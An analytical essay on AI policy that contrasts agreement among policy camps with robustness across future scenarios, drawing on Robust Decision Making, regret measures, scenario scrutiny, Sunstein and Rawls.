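# Two Kinds of Robustness in AI Policy: Agreement Among Camps and Performance Across Scenarios

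## The camps in AI policy and the two meanings of "robust"

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators in the United States have tried to make them publish safety information, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities and their plans for dealing with what they find. California has had such a law, SB 53, since 2025. Requiring this kind of disclosure is a typical goal of AI policy. A goal here means a nearer-term aim that people pursue for its effect on how advanced AI turns out.

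There are two different reasons for calling such a law robust. One is that people who disagree about AI accept it anyway. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, the policy analyst Lam Tran (2025) praised SB 53 as a pragmatic compromise between rival groups. The other reason is that disclosure should do some good however the technology develops. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, but they list transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems among the "no regret" policies, which would help even if that forecast is wrong.

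Readers can check Tran's claim by looking at endorsements, votes and lobbying. The claim about "no regret" policies is harder to check because it requires working out what disclosure would achieve if AI progress stalled, if it were very fast, or if the resulting systems escaped control. A law could have the camps' agreement and still do badly in one of these scenarios, or do well in all of them without that agreement.

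### Four camps

A camp is a group in the AI debate whose members recognisably share beliefs, values and interests. Observers count the camps differently. Tran identifies three, as do Oldenburg and Papyshev. Their paper, *The Stories We Govern By*, compares one manifesto-style text from each camp. Gage (2026) identifies six in *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics. Four camps are enough to show the main disagreements about what AI will do and what it is for. They are accelerationists, safety advocates, AI ethics advocates and national-security hawks.

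Accelerationists expect AI to bring abundance, and they think slowing it down is the larger danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the camp's best-known text, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev find strongly individualist values in the manifesto (ambition, efficiency, risk-taking), with entrepreneurs as the people who move society forward and regulators as an impediment. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, the camp worries that delay will mean fewer lives saved and fewer breakthroughs, and that large companies will use safety rules to shut out small ones.

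Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in startups, and compliance costs weigh more heavily on a startup than on a large incumbent. Gage reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for a single federal AI law in place of state ones. The firm still supports some disclosure. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it proposes an "AI model facts" label listing a model's developer, release date, training data period, intended uses, languages and licence terms. The label would not cover safety tests, though the firm suggests elsewhere in the document that a federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control.

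Safety advocates expect AI systems to become more capable than people, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep them under control. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who are among the most pessimistic, predict that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would wipe out humanity. The camp values survival above all. Many members came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by reason and evidence, and they also give great weight to people who do not yet exist. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from this side of the debate. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

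What safety advocates stand to gain is more disputed. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $530 million into the cause since 2016, according to Justen, whose employer it supports. Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of a network that backs candidates who favour binding rules for the leading labs. Accelerationists think Anthropic is paying for rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. They may be right about one of the company's interests, but that would not settle whether the company is right about the danger.

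AI ethics advocates focus on the systems that companies and governments already use. They point to biased decisions, surveillance, and the poor treatment of workers whose labour goes into training data, and many of them regard superintelligence as a speculative distraction from these problems. They value justice and accountability to the people harmed. The camp's organisations include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which defends a right to refuse to build harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. AI Now's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticises companies that called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and have since changed their position.

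This camp took up documentation early. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, two of its leading figures, worked together on "model cards", the information sheets that developers now widely issue with their models. Gage notes that the camp has influence but spends nothing on elections. Its advocates compete with safety advocates for attention and funds. AlgorithmWatch, a group with similar concerns, points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

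National-security hawks expect AI to shift the balance of power between the United States and China, and want the United States to keep its lead. They focus mostly on chips. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China exploits. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, took up the same theme in December, after senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that may have reached China illegally. The dispute over export controls matters more now that AI systems may help to build their own successors, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats that prospect as central to the dispute.

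Security agencies also have something to gain here. An executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency and other officials a role in reviewing frontier models before release, and established a classified process for setting the benchmarks. A hawk might well prefer that arrangement to a disclosure law, since people in Beijing could also read published test results.

The China hawks are a camp, and about as united as the others, since writers such as Scissors, Wong and McGuire share a view of what AI means for national power and a policy that follows from it. Justen denies that they are a camp, because almost everyone in Washington invokes the need to beat China, and they do so in support of opposite policies. Traditional hawks want to deny China advanced chips, while accelerationists close to the Trump administration want to sell it those chips so that the world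 keeps building on American technology. UnHerd (2025) similarly warned that accelerationists would come to sound like China hawks while continuing with business as usual. This is a good reason to distrust the slogan of beating China.

### Beliefs, values and interests

Each of these descriptions mixes beliefs about the facts (how fast AI will improve, whether people can control it), values (what matters and how much) and interests (what the members stand to gain or lose). This is harmless in ordinary political talk, but it makes it hard to tell what a camp's support for a goal is evidence of, because any of the three can lead a person to the same position.

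Opposition to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed, came from all three. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, recall that some opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom objected that the state was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on premises they did not share. That is largely an objection of principle about what a government may do to people it has not convinced.

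Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill mainly because of his beliefs about the technology. He explains in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he suspected AI models would soon create new biological and cyber risks, but was not confident enough of the timing or nature of the threat to support legislation. He publicly promised to change his mind if models learned to reflect, backtrack and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, its first "reasoning" model. After some weeks of experiments, Ball concluded that this was the breakthrough he had described, and a year later he supported SB 53. SB 53 was also a lighter bill, and Ball thought it was technically more realistic, so o1 may not be the only reason he supported it. But by his own account, he changed his mind because of a fact about AI, one that would have given a company worried about compliance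 costs no reason to change its position.

Some groups hold together with hardly any shared forecast of AI's future. The September edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* includes "AI populists", who care about who holds power over the technology but have no common position on what it will become. People can also share a forecast without forming a camp. Justen points out that the view of AI as a normal technology is widely discussed but has no conferences or lobbyists of its own. The people who proposed it have written a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, without either side founding or joining a camp.

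The camps are also divided internally. Among safety advocates, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to shut down frontier development, while others see Anthropic as the cautious company that may yet save the situation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that safety groups split again in June 2026, over a federal draft that offered audits and transparency in exchange for overriding some state laws. On the accelerationist side, Leicht's *Failing the Future* describes a division between people who think politics will stop the industry unless it acknowledges and manages AI's risks, and campaigners who are still fighting old battles against the "doomers". A claim that accelerationists accept a disclosure law therefore needs to specify which accelerationists and which law.

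A person can also belong to two camps. The Internet Governance Project complains that leading AI companies want to believe both the safety story and the story of a race with China. It singles out Anthropic, which it counts as a supporter of *Pacing the Frontier* even though the company wants to deny China advanced chips. Pacing the frontier would need China's cooperation, and the project calls the combination incoherent. That seems too harsh, because someone who fears uncontrolled AI may want a lead over China in order to have time for caution or something to bargain with. The two aims do conflict in practice, however, and anyone counting a policy's supporters should not treat such a person as two independent opinions.

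### Scenario robustness and cross-camp acceptability

A scenario is one way the facts could turn out. In one, AI improves slowly and does the sort of damage earlier technologies did. In another, it improves fast and proves hard to align. Others depend on what rival states do. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI works with scenarios like these and has run hundreds of simulations in which officials and executives practise responding to disruption from advanced AI.

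A goal has scenario robustness if it performs acceptably, by a stated measure, in every scenario considered. The term means little without the measure, because there are several possible measures and they can rank the same goals differently. Under the disclosure law, if AI spreads slowly, published reports give regulators and researchers a record of failures at modest cost. If AI improves fast and resists control, the same reports might give early warning, or they might arrive too late to act on. Whether the law performs acceptably in that second scenario depends on whether the standard is doing no harm or preventing a catastrophe.

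A goal has cross-camp acceptability if every major camp supports it or at least does not oppose it. This is a fairly low bar, because a goal can meet it even if some camps are indifferent or stay silent to focus on other issues. A goal can also lose this acceptability quickly, because a new coalition or a change in who pays for compliance may turn a camp against it even if the facts about AI have not changed.

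Narayanan and Kapoor ask for both properties in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Because people differ in values and beliefs, they write, policymakers should prefer policies acceptable to stakeholders with a wide range of values. Policymakers should also prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "robustness" only for the second property. They say they hope people with very different expectations of AI will agree on their list of "no regret" policies. They are right to call this a hope, since a policy that would help in every scenario can still conflict with somebody's principles or cost somebody money.

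"No regrets" is also used in two senses. Critics of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Ball helped to conceive, called it a "no regrets" document, meaning that it avoided the hard tradeoffs. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that "no regrets" is exactly the right posture, by which he means choosing actions that are useful whatever shape advanced AI takes and whenever it arrives. They could both be right, because the critics were objecting to the choices the plan avoided, while Ball was defending the expected results of the choices it made.

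The camps can all accept a goal without checking how it would perform in the different futures they expect. For example, a16z can accept a label of model facts because it is cheap, and an ethics advocate can accept it because the public has a right to know, without either asking what the label would do in a world where AI escapes control. Agreement among the camps may therefore show only that governments can adopt a goal, not how it would perform across those futures.

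## Performing well however the facts turn out

To find out how a label listing facts about an AI model would perform if AI escaped control, someone has to describe that future, work out the label's effects in it, and then do the same for other futures. Endorsements don't provide this information. Planners in defence, water supply and climate policy have tested their plans against different futures for decades, because they also have to commit money before they know what they are preparing for.

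### Deep uncertainty

These planners call their situation deep uncertainty. Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology, writing in i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017), uses the term when decision-makers do not know or do not agree on how the system works, how likely each possible future is, and how much each outcome matters. They can list the possibilities but cannot rank them. Legislators working on AI, unlike roulette players, do not know the odds, and they disagree about which outcomes would be bad.

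Forecasters cannot yet say how likely each scenario is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Its median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116. Definitions explain part of the disagreement, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. More data may not resolve these disagreements before governments have to act.

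Policymakers usually predict what will happen and then act on the prediction. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong under deep uncertainty. Either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they act with too much confidence and the plan fails when the future turns out differently. The fight over SB 1047 looks like an example of the first problem, since many opponents rejected the bill's premises.

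### Robust Decision Making

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail.

The idea grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. After Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British task force took weeks to arrive, and everybody knew which forces would meet. Sceptics challenged their colleagues to use the simulations to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for "insight", not prediction, and the sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. The people who later developed RDM thought the sceptics had set the wrong test. A model that cannot predict a war may still help a commander see which mix of ships would do badly, and under what conditions.

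An RDM analysis begins with a discussion of what people want to achieve, what they could do, which facts are uncertain, and how actions lead to results. The analysts build a computer model of how actions lead to results and use it to test each proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, where a future is one combination of values for all the uncertain facts. They then look for what the failures have in common. They might learn, for example, that a city's water plan runs short almost only when rainfall drops sharply while the population grows. They revise the plan and test it again. The revision often includes something to monitor, called a signpost, and a response to have ready if it appears.

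An early application compared carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each technology and how news about it would spread between firms. The analysts kept only versions of the model that reproduced the previous fifty years of growth and energy use, and used an algorithm to search for the most diverse set of them. The resulting 1,611 futures differed by as much as a factor of ten in their emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century. Taxes and subsidies together were the most dependable choice by two different measures.

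Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also presents these methods as a way to repair conversations between experts, officials and the public, which is a separate use from finding where a policy fails.

### Three measures and a worked example

In the RDM literature, a robust policy is one that performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts quantify "performs well" in several ways. Here, u(p, s) denotes the payoff of policy p in scenario s.

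The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each policy by its worst result and choosing the policy whose worst result is best. This rule is known as maximin:

worst(p) = the minimum, over all s, of u(p, s)

Leonard Savage proposed looking at regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy would have done there. The rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

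regret(p, s) = best(s) − u(p, s), where best(s) is the highest payoff that any policy on the list gets in s

A third measure is the share of the n scenarios in which a policy reaches some threshold t:

share(p) = (number of scenarios in which u(p, s) ≥ t) ÷ n

The following table uses invented payoffs to compare four policies with doing nothing, which scores zero in every scenario. The transparency law requires disclosure, as California's does. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before releasing their most capable models. Verification research is research into ways rivals could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and here it is combined with data centres secure enough to stop spies from stealing a model. The statement of principles is not binding.

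| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, hard alignment | Fast progress, hostile state rivalry | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Licensing | −4 | 6 | 1 | −4 | 6 |
| Verification research and secure data centres | −1 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Statement of principles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The transparency law and the statement of principles tie for best under maximin, because neither ever does worse than zero. An official who applied the rule mechanically could therefore issue the statement and do nothing more.

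Minimax regret instead favors verification and security. The best available payoffs in the three scenarios are 2, 6 and 5. Verification and security fall short of these by 3, 1 and 0, so their maximum regret is 3. The transparency law matches the best policy if progress is slow but falls 5 short in each of the other scenarios. Licensing is the best policy if alignment is hard but falls 6 short if progress is slow. The statement's maximum regret is also 6.

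The share of scenarios in which a policy passes depends on the threshold. If the policy only has to do no harm (t = 0), transparency and the statement pass in every scenario. At t = 1, transparency, licensing and the verification package each pass in two of the three scenarios. For thresholds above 1 and up to 5, the verification package passes in the most scenarios. Licensing leads only at a threshold of 6.

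"Never harmful" and "never far from the best" are therefore different standards, and no policy in this table meets both. The transparency law is never harmful, but in two of the three futures it misses most of the available benefit. Verification and security waste some money if progress is slow, but they are never more than 3 points from the best choice.

The term "no regret" obscures this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions fail. The transparency law has this property, but such a policy can still have high regret by Savage's measure. Kwakkel uses "no regrets" for a plan that gives little cause for regret however the future turns out, which is closer to Savage. He also mentions another definition, on which a plan is robust if uncertainty barely affects its expected performance. On that definition alone, the statement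 of principles would be the most robust option in the table, because it achieves nothing in every scenario.

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) identified conditions under which different measures of robustness rank options alike and conditions under which they do not, and tested the scheme on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. When the measures disagree, somebody has to choose between them, and each has a weakness that matters for AI.

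Maximin rankings depend on the baseline. The payoffs above are relative to doing nothing, but in some futures doing nothing may be a disaster. Suppose inaction leads to an outcome of 0 if progress is slow, −20 if alignment is hard and −10 under hostile rivalry. Adding these to the payoffs gives a worst outcome of −19 for the transparency law, −15 for verification and security, and −14 for licensing. Licensing now ranks first under maximin instead of last. Regret does not change, because all payoffs within a scenario shift by the same amount. So an official who wants to "avoid the worst" has to decide whether that means avoiding harm from the policy or avoiding catastrophe from any cause.

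A policy's regret depends on the other options. For example, a fifth policy, sweeping deregulation to speed up the use of AI, might have payoffs of 9, −5 and −5. Its maximum regret would be 11, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding it would raise the best available payoff under slow progress from 2 to 9. The maximum regret of the verification package would then rise to 10 and that of the transparency law only to 7, so the transparency law would become the choice under the rule. A lobbyist could exploit this by getting an extreme proposal onto the list.

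RDM analysts deal with such disputes partly by asking what a person would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. In the original table, if the two fast scenarios are equally likely, the transparency law does better on average than verification and security only when the chance of slow progress is above 60 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent disagrees a good deal about AI with someone who puts it at 50 per cent, but verification and security does better on average under either estimate.

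### Scenario scrutiny

To fill in a row of such a table, an analyst needs to know what the policy would do, and many proposals for advanced AI are too vague for that. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests a simpler test. The writer sets out, step by step, a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether all the actors are following their incentives. If the writer can't produce such a story in which the policy solves the hard problems, the group considers that "a big red flag".

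Some proposals are what the group calls "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes, without content. Its example is a call for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Someone who proposes this and then tries to write the story may find that they had little in mind beyond approval of democracy. The group adds that others who propose it may well have a plan. In the table, the statement of principles is a pure applause light. Maximin could not distinguish it from the transparency law, but scenario scrutiny can, because the statement changes nothing in any story.

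Other proposals turn out to be flawed or incomplete when someone writes out a scenario in detail. Retraining workers made sense when machines took over some jobs and created others, but it fails in a scenario where AI can also do the new jobs. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out what happens after the United States wins, and the AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the country would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. The group also found a mistake of its own by writing a scenario. In a draft, it had the United States and China agree to pause development, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, so it added a crash programme to build it.

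The longest example applies liability, which makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, to the scenario in *AI 2027*. An American company, OpenBrain, is using its AI system Agent-4 internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, and does not know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give up the lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but the group cannot see how it would affect this decision.

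That argument is persuasive about OpenBrain's dilemma but applies less to liability in general, as the group concedes. Somebody who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can write a different story, in which courts still function and the threat of damages makes companies careful. Somebody else may want liability only as a modest part of a larger package. The group fairly asks them how likely the story is in which the policy matters, and how far they had to depart from their own expectations to reach it.

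A policy needs only one plausible success to pass this test, whereas scenario robustness requires acceptable performance in every scenario considered. Licensing would pass easily because it scores 6 under hard alignment, even though it scores −4 under slow progress. The AI Futures Project agrees that passing is not enough, and compares it to the blueprint a builder has to submit with a bid.

The group also admits several drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on unimportant details, since a story doesn't show which parts its writer is sure of. Busy officials may not read it. Writing something out in detail can make the writer more confident without making them less confused, and people tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it vividly. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on a single future, so it wants policies that would also work in many others.

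The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, shows how hard it is to write a large plan that performs well however the facts turn out. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader praised the detail but pointed out that the plan seems to need political leaders who have adopted the safety camp's view of AI by 2028, and that it leaves out a future in which Washington takes over the AI companies. In *Europe 2031*, Weiler (2026) similarly objected that another scenario, which argues that Europe should build many more data centres, relied on assumptions left implicit in the narrative. Writing a scenario forces the writer to describe events concretely, but the reasons for expecting those events can remain unstated.

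### How far the work on AI has got

No one seems to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI policy, with a model and thousands of futures, but there are several partial ones. The closest is *AI Preparedness* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The centre's researchers began with more than forty policies for Europe and kept twenty that they judged to do well in five futures. Depending on the future, AI progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate after an AI incident, or AI takes over its own development.

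Seven staff members independently rated each policy's political tractability from 1 to 3, and separately judged how it would perform in each future and whether it might backfire. A unified European capital market got the lowest mark for tractability but still made the list, because access to capital seemed valuable in all five futures. Separate ratings are the right way to keep the two properties apart, although CFG combined them again at the selection stage by favouring tractable policies.

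The evaluators rated performance in words, calling a policy "critical" in one future and of "moderate value" in another. CFG says these ratings rest on expert opinion, not quantitative modelling. Nobody worked out how far each policy falls short of the best alternative, so the list is better evidence that the policies would help than that they would come close to the best choice. CFG also warns against adopting only some of the policies, because they depend on one another. But the evaluators scored each policy separately, using a method that CFG acknowledges does not capture those connections, so nobody has tested how well half the list would work on its own.

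AI policy lacks the models that make this kind of analysis possible for climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 possible states of the world. It calculates each policy's regret in each state, which is the welfare lost compared with the best policy for that state, and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also tries selecting by average regret. These calculations rely on climate economists' models, which turn a path of emission cuts into a figure for welfare. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law would change the chance that a misaligned system escapes. An RDM analysis does not need a model that predicts well, but it does need one that links the policy to the outcome, and for the most important outcomes in AI that link is guesswork.

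Other groups have focused on the scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five for departments to test their policies against. It gives no likelihoods and leaves British policy out of the scenarios so that departments can add it. Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust tried testing policies with people instead of a model. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop in Washington where 46 people from AI labs, unions, civil society and international bodies looked for labour policies worth starting in 2026 whether AI's effects by 2030 were "Slow" or "Fast". They voted for the proposals they found most promising, which in the American discussions included more training and broader unemployment insurance. The vote recorded participants' support rather than how well the proposals would perform, and many participants were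 uneasy that the solutions might not match the disruption of the Fast future.

Two further works recommend practices from RDM without carrying out the analysis. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, so that an authority could look for gaps before a crisis. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They also advise against planning around easy scenarios, because preparations for hard ones often serve well in easier ones too. Licensing is an exception in the table, since it is the best preparation for hard alignment but the worst mistake if progress is slow.

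### Who chooses the scenarios

A sceptic can rightly object that whoever writes the list of scenarios decides the result. For example, we could add to the table a scenario in which a government or company uses its lead in AI to seize power at home. Secure data centres might help it do so, and published information might help others stop it, so we could score the verification package −4, the transparency law 3, and the other policies 0. The package's maximum regret would then be 7, and the transparency law, whose maximum regret would still be 5, would become the choice by minimax regret. The maximin result would stay the same, with the transparency law tied with the statement of principles.

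The share of scenarios in which a policy passes can change without any new future being added. With a threshold of 2, the verification package passes in two of the original three scenarios and the transparency law in one. If somebody splits slow progress into two versions with the same payoffs, each policy passes in two of four. Two of GO-Science's five scenarios involve slow progress, and only one, Take-Off, has misaligned systems that pose severe risks. A policy that failed only in Take-Off would pass in 80 per cent of scenarios, but that figure would reflect how the office divided up the future, not how likely a takeoff is.

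Real lists of scenarios also depend on judgement at several points. In 2023, GO-Science built its original set from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. CFG's *The future of AI*, the source of the think tank's five futures, varies two things, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, but not how hard AI is to align. Generating thousands of futures by computer reduces the role of judgement, but the computer can vary only what somebody has put into the model.

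Testing a policy across scenarios is still useful, but a claim of scenario robustness is incomplete without the list of scenarios, the measure of performance and the rival policies, since changing any of them can reverse the conclusion. If analysts disclose all three, a critic who suspects bias can name a missing scenario and show how the policy performs in it.

An RDM analyst also uses the futures in which a policy fails to revise it. Suppose independent inspectors oversee the secure data centres so that no single government or company controls them, and this lowers the package's score by one point in each of the two fast scenarios but raises it from −4 to 1 in the seizure of power. The revised package scores −1, 4, 4 and 1. Even with the original version still on the list, the revised package has a maximum regret of 3, which puts it ahead of the transparency law again.

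## Being acceptable to people who disagree

A camp may accept a goal gladly, grudgingly or without having thought about it, so its acceptance is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Four grades of acceptance

Suppose Congress considers a bill that would make frontier developers report serious AI incidents to a federal office. Safety advocates actively support the bill and campaign for it because they want the early warning. AI ethics advocates endorse it because the reports would document harm to workers and the public, but they put their effort into other causes. Accelerationists dislike the bill but tolerate it as part of a bargain, because the same package includes preemption, which means that federal law would displace state laws. National-security hawks are busy with chip exports and do not object.

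Every camp accepts this imaginary bill, but each could stop accepting it for a different reason. If a later Congress removed the preemption, accelerationists would have no reason to keep their side of the bargain. Hawks might object once somebody pointed out that foreign intelligence services could read the reports. Ethics advocates would probably keep accepting the bill unless the office ignored the harms they care about.

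The four grades combine how much a camp will do for a goal with why the camp accepts it, and these can vary separately. A company may lobby hard for a bill it wants only because of the preemption. Anyone recording a camp's position should therefore note both its effort and its reasons.

Failure to object is the weakest grade of acceptance, because people can easily accept a policy if they haven't noticed anything they would lose by it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents played people with different backgrounds and developed policies for governing swarms of AI systems. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The agents then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, limits on government surveillance competed for money with personal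 ownership of data. The outcomes varied more, and some participants risked being dissatisfied. AI agents may be more agreeable than the people they imitate, but the same method should work on a real camp, whose members can say what they would give up to get the goal.

### Agreeing on the result but not the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people endorse the same decision for different reasons. He argues that people in legal disputes try to agree on the outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave fundamental principles alone. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

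Suppose a city refuses a permit for a march because officials dislike the marchers' opinions. One judge thinks free speech matters because voters need to hear every side. Another thinks people have a right to express themselves, and a third distrusts any official with the power to censor. All three can rule for the marchers on the narrow ground that a city may not choose between marches by their message. None of them has to give up a theory to do so, although a case about commercial advertising might divide them.

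Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) notes that people can also agree on an abstraction, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it requires. That kind of agreement relies on ambiguity, whereas an incompletely theorized agreement on AI policy, as used below, is agreement on a particular measure.

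### Principle and truce

Ethics advocates and accelerationists both accept the imaginary incident bill, but the accelerationists' acceptance depends on what they get in return. The philosopher John Rawls (1987) drew a similar contrast in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*. He called one kind of agreement a modus vivendi and compared it to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. The states draft the terms so that neither gains by breaking them, and each complies while that remains true, but either would pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions changed.

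His historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either would have stopped once it became dominant.

In an overlapping consensus, people with opposed doctrines support the same principles, each on moral grounds from their own doctrine. Rawls imagines a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill, and a third person who finds the political values sufficient without any wider doctrine. None of them would withdraw support if their own side came to power, which is Rawls's test of whether people support a principle for its own sake.

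We could apply the test to the incident bill by asking whether accelerationists would keep the reporting duty after winning both Congress and the White House. The support for regulation that AI Now accuses companies of abandoning fits the pattern of a modus vivendi, though some companies may have changed their minds on the merits. A camp can want more than the bill provides and still pass the test. For example, safety advocates who won power might add licensing and keep the reporting duty.

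Rawls was writing about principles of justice for a society's basic institutions, and most AI laws need less agreement than those principles do. A bargain may also be more stable than he thought. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* re-examines his three objections to a democratic modus vivendi: that it relies on self-regarding reasoning, that it commits citizens to institutions but not to the cooperation that sustains them, and that it becomes unstable when power shifts. These objections rest on claims about people's incentives to comply, so they can be tested against evidence, and better incentives might make a bargain last.

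In Rawls's account, principled support survives a shift in power only as long as people keep their views, and views about AI can change quickly, as Dean Ball's did after the release of o1. A camp that supports a law because of a forecast may abandon it if the forecast proves wrong, while a company that accepted the same law in exchange for preemption has no reason to reconsider.

### An agreement between near-term and long-term concerns

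Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), they considered the split between researchers who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on what much more capable systems might do. They thought people often exaggerated the split, and argued that it need not prevent cooperation even where it was real. A united community would have more influence, while public quarrels might lead policymakers to treat it as a collection of interest groups. They also thought the opportunity might not last, since ideas about AI and the interests around it would become harder to change.

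They supported this with three historical cases. A public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 gave nanotechnology a reputation as a divided field. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and scientists opposed to missile defence helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that unity helps, but they are weaker evidence that unity helps even without shared reasons. The opponents of missile defence, for example, shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence, which they taught to officials.

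Stix and Maas set two conditions for using an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement has to look intractable, at least in the time available, and both sides have to want to address the same urgent practical problem. They admit that others might dispute whether AI policy meets these conditions.

The joint projects they proposed include:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
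- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate against AI-enabled disinformation
- limits on technologies that covertly steer people's behaviour

The reasons differ most clearly for the last of these. Someone focused on the near term may fear surveillance and manipulation by companies, while someone focused on the long term may fear "value lock-in", in which one generation or faction uses technology to keep its values in force indefinitely. Both could vote for the same restrictions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal about one of the main AI research conferences, adds better measurement to the list of things that people with different priorities can agree on.

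Stix and Maas concede several drawbacks. Such an agreement may break down unexpectedly over a new question because nobody has established its limits. It is also a stopgap, and reaching it too early may end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. If the parties are careless, they may agree on a vague value such as "responsible AI development" instead of a measure such as certification with specified safety tests. They would then have stopped discussing their differences without gaining a policy.

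They also expect these agreements to support longer-lasting rules that neither assume further advances in AI nor become obsolete if those advances come. This is a claim about scenario robustness, but they do not analyze how the proposed rules would perform. Two communities could agree on limits to manipulation that work against today's advertising systems but fail against much more persuasive ones.

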